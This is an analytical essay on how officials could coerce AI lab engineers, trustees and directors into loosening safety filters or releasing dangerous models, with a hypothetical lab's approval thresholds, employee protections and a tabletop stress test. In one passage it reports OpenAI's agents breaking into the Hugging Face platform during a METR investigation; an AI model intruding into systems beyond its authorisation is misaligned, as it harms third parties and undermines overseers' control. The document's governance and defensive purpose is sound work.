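Technical rules protect the weights and filters, but directors and executives can still change the policy behind them. Anthropic divides power at the top between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company's seven founders. The trust has five seats and can elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders jointly control a special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

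Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders normally decide by majority how to vote their share. If they can't form a majority, its votes split in the same way as the public's. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder to replace the whole board quickly.

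The trust and the founders are far removed from a contract that an official wants signed tomorrow. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence decisions mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), found no explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. If the chief executive gave up a red line under pressure, the trustees could replace directors afterward, but the customer might already have the model.

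The trustees may get some warning. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain acts, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Notice would help against a forced handover of a model, but perhaps not against a change to a usage policy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the agreement governing the trust was still secret shortly before the company filed to go public, so outsiders couldn't check how many trustees it takes to remove a director.

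Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. These should help a trustee resist investors, but a government can also apply pressure that isn't financial. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four current trustees. Stubbs advises the US government on defense through the JASON group. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, which needs good relations with officials. Neil "Buddy" Shah leads a global health charity that works with governments. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, is probably the hardest to threaten through his career. All four live largely within the US government's reach, though nobody is known to have pressured any of them.

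A trustee might also hope for a job at the company. The fifth seat became vacant in August when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. Barring trustees from joining the company for a few years after they leave the trust would remove the doubt.

All seven founders would lose money if the company were hurt, so requiring four of them to agree offers less protection than it appears to. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, each stake was worth roughly $21 billion, so a blacklisting that cut the share price by a tenth would have cost each founder about $2 billion on paper. Their pledges to give away 80 percent of their equity reduce their personal losses, but the causes they want to fund would lose the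 rest.

Officials could also pressure directors through their other jobs. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Novartis needs American regulators to approve its drugs, so an official could use those approvals to pressure Narasimhan without mentioning AI.

A vacant board seat can also reduce the number of people needed to make a decision. Before the listing, Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie on the board, according to loops. One of the seven seats was vacant, so he and two other directors could outvote the remaining three. With a full board, he would have needed three others.

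Employees also have a small part in the system. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that the board's nominating committee can object when the trust chooses one designated director or removes that director without cause, and employees then vote on it. Thousands of people are hard to threaten one by one, but many of them own shares in the company, so a single threat to its business could influence them all.

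### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that they had acted because trust had broken down, not because of worries about AI safety. The case still shows that a body with the legal power to make a decision may be unable to sustain it if employees and investors oppose it.

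The company has since changed its structure. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker reports that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote.

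At OpenAI, an internal group assesses each model's risks, but Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can block that decision. A government that wanted a dangerous model released would therefore need one person to approve it and enough committee members to do nothing. It is much easier to get a frightened person to stay silent than to sign something, and silence looks the same as honest agreement. OpenAI could make it harder to pressure the committee into inaction by requiring a majority of its members to approve each major release in writing.

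Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Staying off the commercial board gives him some independence from OpenAI's profits, but American universities depend on federal research money, which the Trump administration has already withheld from several of them. The agreement with California helps because an official in Washington can't cancel it. It also gives the state's attorney general some influence over the lab, which a future attorney general could abuse.

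### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators make it harder to keep a decision secret, though they can't veto it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as a promise to go ahead with embedded evaluators even if rivals adopt none of Anthropic's other proposals for slowing AI development. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

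Larkfield's evaluator can report only what the two log analysts pass on. If each analyst independently has a 0.3 probability of staying silent under pressure, the evaluator learns nothing with probability 0.09. If Larkfield let the evaluator read the logs directly, a problem in them would go unreported only if all three people stayed silent. The probability of that is 0.027 if the evaluator also has an independent 0.3 probability of staying silent.

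A government could press the evaluators, or whoever at the lab approves redactions or delays. METR can disclose that Anthropic has removed something, and a suspicious redaction may lead a journalist or a senator to ask about it. But a delay leaves no visible gap, so a month's delay could hide a brief breach until it no longer matters. A lab could reduce this risk by setting a short deadline for its objections and letting evaluators report a suspected breach of a red line to the board immediately.

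Evaluators would be least useful in classified work, where the agency they might criticize controls their access.

### Emergencies, blame and elected governments

A good rule lets one engineer shut a model down or tighten a filter, so staff usually don't have to wait for three signatures while attackers are exploiting a flaw. It requires several approvals only to loosen a safeguard or copy the weights, and delaying those by a few hours is seldom dangerous. There are exceptions, such as when a faulty filter blocks a hospital's requests. In those cases, a lab could let two people make a change that expires after a few hours unless others approve it. An official could still press someone into shutting the model down, but customers would notice quickly and the lab could turn it back on.

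Shared decisions can also leave nobody feeling responsible. The second approver may assume that the first checked the request, and each member of a committee may blame the majority. Adding approvers can make this worse. The best remedy is to give each person a separate question, so that one checks whether the contract allows the change and another checks what it does to the model. Each should also write down a reason, because an approver who has to explain her decision can't so easily tell herself that it didn't matter.

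Dal Bó considers a committee whose members can change its voting rule. If any one of them can demand unanimity, an outsider can no longer push through a decision that harms the members more than it benefits the outsider. But every member then has a veto, which he expects would make a real committee "quite ineffective". A lab could let members demand unanimity only for acts that would break a red line, and decide everything else by ordinary majority.

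A threshold rule stops the government from getting what it wants by frightening one engineer when no law requires the lab to provide it. The most serious objection is that this lets Anthropic's founders and trustees frustrate an elected government, even though voters chose neither group and the trustees choose their own successors. They shouldn't be able to defeat a valid law or court order, and the rule doesn't give them that power. The government can still buy from another company, take the lab to court or ask the legislature for a new law.

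That reply is weaker when the lab is in the wrong. Rules that help a lab resist an abusive official could also help a reckless lab delay a legitimate safety order. A lab should therefore decide in advance who checks whether an order is valid and how it will comply with a valid one. It should also publish the rules of any body that can block a decision, because a trust is hard to defend as a public safeguard if the public can't read its terms.

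A threshold rule does not protect against an order to the whole company. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 2026 letter legally bound Anthropic regardless of what its engineers, trustees or founders thought. But an official who has to send such a letter must put his demand in writing and cite some authority for it, and the company can challenge it in court. This is an improvement over a quiet phone call to one employee, although the company may still lose.

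An official may also try to get rid of the threshold rule first. If Larkfield's chief executive can repeal the rule alone, the official needs to press only the chief executive. Changing the rule, its list of approvers or the software that enforces it should require at least as many approvals as breaking the red line.

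## Supporting a threatened employee and testing the arrangements

A threshold rule gives officials less reason to threaten an engineer, but it doesn't help her if one does so anyway. The lab can help by reducing what she stands to lose. In the earlier example, losing her visa would cost her $400,000, keeping her word was worth $50,000 to her, and she gave in once she put the chance of punishment above one in eight. If Larkfield promised in advance to cover $250,000 of the loss, she would give in only if she put that chance above one in three. Larkfield would pay only if an official carried out the threat.

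### What a lab can arrange in advance

An early green card application usually costs only $10,000 to $20,000 in legal, advertising and filing fees, which large technology companies routinely pay. Starting early also has a legal advantage, because once the government has approved Larkfield's immigrant petition and 180 days have passed, the engineer can generally keep extending her H-1B even if Larkfield withdraws the petition.

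Sponsorship can still fail because officials stall it, as they did when they suspended Microsoft's applications, or because the employer changes its mind. *IBM gives H-1B employees 3 weeks to choose* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that IBM is ending visa and green card sponsorship for most of its consulting jobs and gave affected H-1B employees three weeks to choose between relocating and losing their jobs. A company also has a reason to delay, since an employee waiting for a green card is less likely to quit. Researchers with strong records can petition for a green card without an employer or a labor certification. Larkfield could pay for that, though an Indian engineer would still have to wait in the queue.

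If FBI agents visit the employee, Larkfield's lawyers can't also represent her. They work for the company, which can give prosecutors whatever she tells its lawyers. Her interests may soon diverge from the company's. Larkfield may want to look cooperative when she would be wiser to say nothing, or it may want her to hold out when she would do better to take a deal.

Larkfield can pay for a separate lawyer for the employee, as companies under investigation often do and as MIT did for Gang Chen. Professional rules allow this if she consents, the company doesn't interfere and the lawyer doesn't share her confidential information with it. A first consultation might cost a few thousand dollars. But a lawyer who gets most of his clients from Larkfield may hesitate to advise one of them to testify against the company, so she should be free to choose someone it has never hired.

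A government can also press the company to stop paying an employee's legal fees. When federal prosecutors investigated the accounting firm KPMG over tax shelters, it capped legal fees at $400,000 a person, paid only for those who cooperated with the government and stopped paying for anyone prosecutors charged. In *United States v. Stein* (2008), an appeals court held the government responsible for this and upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 former partners and employees. Larkfield could make such pressure harder to apply by committing itself to pay in a contract signed now, or by giving the money to an independent trustee.

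The contract has to name the employees it protects, because many companies guarantee indemnification only to directors and officers. Indemnification means that the company covers a person's legal costs and some other losses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as its state of incorporation, and Delaware lets companies indemnify employees who acted in good faith. Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer who held the title of vice president, asked the bank to pay his lawyers after prosecutors charged him with stealing trading code. After years of litigation, a Delaware judge ruled in 2016 that he hadn't shown he was an officer.

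A defense fund has to cover the largest group that one measure can affect. If four filter engineers lost their visas together, Larkfield's promise would cost $1 million. If prosecutors charged all five, their trials might cost $2.5 million. Larkfield could afford either, but money can't shorten a prison sentence or restore a visa. The company would also have a strong incentive not to pay for an employee who had copied documents to expose it, which is another argument for an independent trustee.

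Some companies already advise staff on travel. Fortune (2025) quoted a confidential letter that told foreign technology staff to put off unnecessary trips during the Trump administration's first months. In December 2025, Apple and Google warned some employees on visas not to leave the country because long consulate delays could strand them abroad (Allyn, 2025, *Apple, Google tell workers on visas to avoid leaving the U.S*). The advice costs a company almost nothing, but an employee who follows it may miss a parent's funeral. The advice also can't stop officials from acting against her inside the country.

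Relocation works better against arrest or deportation. Twitter used it for its India head and Google for its Russian staff, and Microsoft opened an office in Vancouver in 2007 partly for people who couldn't get US visas. Moving a family can cost a lab tens of thousands of dollars, and a spouse may have to give up a career. An engineer who moves to Toronto may also need an export license to keep working with the weights, and if she can't get one, the official will still have removed her from the filter.

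### After an official makes contact

An employee who is threatened should be able to call an independent lawyer, who would then tell one designated director without going through the employee's manager. This would cost little beyond the lawyer's fees. California already requires large labs to run an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, but no frontier lab seems to have publicly described a channel for employees to report threats against them. The arrangement will fail if employees believe they will lose their jobs for using it, or if the director passes the report to someone who is also under pressure.

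Once she reports a threat, Larkfield should suspend her right to approve changes to the filter, keep her on full pay, and set a date to review the suspension. She can then truthfully tell the official that she can't help. Similarly, US military commanders can temporarily suspend people from nuclear weapons duties over illness or a family crisis without treating the suspension as a punishment.

The number of required approvals must stay the same. If three of the remaining four engineers must agree, and each independently gives in with probability 0.3, the chance that the filter is removed falls from 0.16 to 0.08. If Larkfield lowered the threshold to two so that work could continue, the chance would rise to 0.35.

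Suspending a log analyst would be a mistake, because an official who wants the logs unread would be pleased to see her moved. Larkfield should leave her in place and add a third person to read the logs.

A visa holder needs more care, because a large change in her duties may require an amended H-1B petition, which would put her file in front of the department that is threatening her. Larkfield should therefore suspend only her approval right and leave the rest of her job unchanged. Above all, it must not let the suspension turn into a dismissal. *Meta layoffs put four employees on visa at risk of leaving US* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that four visa holders faced possible removal from the country after layoffs at Meta.

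The board should hear about the threat within a day, directly from the employee's lawyer if the threat came through the chief executive. Telling the public might deter the official most, because he could no longer apply pressure privately. The company and the employee are also most likely to disagree about this step, since publicity that helps Larkfield may hurt her career. She should therefore be able to veto anything that identifies her.

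The law may forbid publicity, as it does for some national security orders. Some companies have responded with a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no such order, which they drop when one arrives. Reddit published one in its transparency report for 2014 and left it out of the next. A lab could similarly state every quarter that no official has threatened its staff over a safety commitment, though a frightened executive could keep signing the statement after it was no longer true.

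### The 2026 open letter and the brief

Staff can also try to protect one another by acting together. In late February 2026, as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their companies' leaders to "put aside their differences" and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

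The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers of the open letter from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* put the total at more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. About half had withheld their names, but all were verified current employees. By March 10 nearly 900 people had signed, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* puts the number at almost a thousand. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits on its Gemini models.

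The signers thought the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that its rival would give in. They argued that this could work only while employees didn't know "where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Jimmy Hoffa's alleged trick on jurors also relied on them not knowing each other's positions. A public list of names is a reasonable response because it lets employees see who else has taken a stand.

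On March 9, hours after Anthropic sued the government, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean was among them and that they signed in a personal capacity. According to a story on Newswav, they called the designation "improper and arbitrary" and argued that the best current systems could not safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting.

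OpenAI made its Pentagon deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline despite the letter, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly criticized the blacklisting the next day. Anthropic later won most of its case before Judge Lin and lost before the D.C. Circuit, and it is hard to say how much the brief influenced either court. No signer is publicly known to have lost a job or a visa over the letter or the brief.

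In 2018, employees' objections helped persuade Google not to renew its work on Project Maven, in which the military used AI to analyze drone footage. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, as Nolan notes, so the objections didn't limit what the Pentagon could buy.

### Staff demands for a say over safety

On July 28, 2026, staff of several labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case the world ever needs them. A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*). More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including several senior executives such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across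 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to a political group that supports tighter safety rules and opposes a network backed by the company's president, Greg Brockman (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). Brockman later dropped plans to give $25 million to a pro-AI group that some researchers had criticized. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) also reports that employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation toward supporting it. A company spokesperson attributed its positions to the progress of its technology. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. An official who has frightened a chief executive may therefore still face resistance from scientists the company can't easily replace.

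On October 1 OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR while it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, which she had been authorized to use for recruiting and had asked the IT department to disconnect (Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

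Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published its detailed reasons. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI went ahead with its embedded assessors the following month.

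The firings matter for state pressure too, although no official is known to have been involved. Korbak and others wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. An employee who doesn't know which conversations could get her fired is unlikely to tell an outside evaluator that an official has called her. Korbak and others proposed written rules about whom staff may talk to, which would be easy to adopt and would also help an employer that really needs to punish leaks.

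### Whether numbers protect a signer

Signing a letter with a large group protects citizens much better than visa holders. Suppose 900 people sign, 450 of them by name, and an annoyed official has time to punish five. If he picks at random among the names, each named signer's risk is about 1 percent, and with $400,000 to lose, her expected loss is about $4,400. But if he punishes people through their visas, he can only pick from the named signers who hold them. If there are 20, each one's risk is 25 percent and her expected loss is $100,000, twice what holding out was worth to the Larkfield engineer.

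There is little evidence about how visa holders behave, and nobody seems to have published how many signers of either 2026 document held visas. Bruce, a scientist gathering signatures for a letter to the Boston Globe, advised people with vulnerable immigration status not to sign. This is only one person's advice. It is sensible, but an organizer who gives it will end up with a list that underrepresents the people most exposed to pressure.

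The use of anonymity suggests that signers weigh the risk. About half the signers of the 2024 "right to warn" letter withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The more than 1,000 Amazon employees who criticized their company's AI plans in 2025 also withheld theirs (Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). Only 24 percent of the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" did the same. That statement asked the government for help instead of opposing it, and many signers could see their own bosses on the list. The comparison is only suggestive, because these were different people at different companies.

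An anonymous signer can still be identified. Someone has to verify that the signer works at the lab, and a leak or subpoena could expose any record of that check. If only visa holders withhold their names, others on a small team can also guess who they are. Citizens who sign anonymously too make guessing harder.

Acting together protects employees best when their employer can't replace them. In the 2023 revolt that restored Altman at OpenAI, about 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter backing him. Google, with well over 100,000 employees, fired about 50 in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. A visa officer doesn't need a lab's engineers, so even a letter signed by every employee protects them only indirectly, by giving their employer a stronger reason to defend them.

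### A test on paper

An outside assessor can test, without threatening anyone, whether a commitment would survive pressure. The assessor chooses one commitment and lists its key people and what each could do, then considers one pressure measure at a time, assuming that everyone it reaches gives in. For each measure, the assessor records whether the commitment fails, who would notice and how soon. This deliberately harsh assumption tests whether the lab depends on its employees' courage, so a lab with brave employees may still fail.

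Suppose Larkfield now requires three of its five filter engineers to approve switching off the surveillance filter, and requires two people to copy the weights. Four of the five engineers and one of the two log analysts hold H-1B visas. The analysts read the logs every Monday, and the directors review small government contracts once a quarter.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Does the red line fail? | Who would notice | How soon |
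|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new visa rule | 4 filter engineers, 1 log analyst | Yes, 3 approvals are enough | The other analyst | Up to 7 days |
| A criminal investigation | Head of fine-tuning | Yes, in the next model | 10 fine-tuning staff | About a day |
| A threat to an employee's parents | 1 person with access to the weights | No, a second person must agree | The second person | The same day |
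| The arrest of a sales manager abroad | Chief executive | Yes, a small contract needs one signature | The directors | Up to 90 days |
| Loss of a clearance | Chief executive | No, unless the directors appoint someone more willing | The directors | The same day |

Three of the five measures cross the red line. The time it takes to notice a failure matters as much as the failure itself, because an agency that needs the filter off for one week of protests could finish before the analyst opens the logs. Reading the logs daily would cut the delay to a day.

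Larkfield could then fix the weak points and run the test again. If it transferred approval rights from two of the H-1B engineers to people exposed to different pressures, the visa rule would affect only two approvers. It could also require the head of safety to approve any weakening of refusals, and two directors to sign every contract with a security agency. The red line would then hold against any one of the five measures. It could still fail if a government combined two of them, for example by using the visa rule against two approvers and threatening the parents of a third, so the assessor should also test the ten possible pairs.

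The assessor should also test the support, for example by calling the reporting line on a Friday evening and timing how long it takes to reach a lawyer. Google's executive in Moscow had 24 hours to respond, and Anthropic had 90 minutes in June 2026. With the board's permission, the assessor could ask for the filter to be removed from a dummy account and see who objects. Nobody should send an employee a fake threat, because it would be cruel and staff might later dismiss a real one as a drill.

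A state could use the finished test to choose whom to threaten, so the assessor should identify people by role, keep the detailed version offline and publish only which commitments passed.

### Warning signs between tests

Unexplained departures are the most visible sign. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned on February 9, 2026, writing that the world was "in peril" without specifying why he was leaving (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Nothing connects his resignation to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was under way at the time. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned that September and explained publicly that he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). An assessor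 can investigate a stated reason like Coxon's, but should speak privately with anyone who leaves without giving one.

One departure is weak evidence of pressure, since safety researchers often leave labs. If 15 percent of staff leave in an ordinary year, Larkfield should expect to lose about five of its 34 key persons. At that rate, the chance that three of the five filter engineers leave in a given quarter is below one in a thousand if they decide independently. There might still be an innocent explanation, such as all three joining the same startup, so the assessor should ask why they left.

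Reassigned signers are easier to miss, but comparing the names on the last two risk reports takes only a few minutes, and a new name is a reason to ask where the old signer went. Edits to policies can be found by comparing versions in web archives. In February 2025, for example, Google visibly removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. No threat to an employee is known to have caused that change, and competition for military contracts is enough to explain it.

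A report may lapse only because someone was busy. The lapse is more worrying if the report was due shortly after a government demand, or if the lab also stops publishing a statement it used to repeat. The assessor should therefore record the dates of official demands alongside the list of changes, and look most closely at weeks that contain both.

### What an assessor cannot see

An assessor can count the employees on visas but can't measure how much an employee would endure to keep a promise, or know that someone called her mother last night. Asking all employees about their debts, affairs and relatives would create the kind of file that officials could use against them. The assessor also can't know what an official intends, and in classified work may not learn that a contract exists.

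Governments and labs both withhold information. The White House's framework for testing models before release is secret, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, so an assessor may not know what officials are entitled to ask of a lab. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An assessor who depends on the lab for logs and interviews may see fewer problems than the lab actually has.

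Even an accurate test result goes out of date quickly. If the one filter engineer who is a citizen leaves in the spring, her replacement may have an H-1B visa and a father in Tehran. Larkfield should repeat the test whenever a key employee is replaced, rather than wait for the next annual audit.
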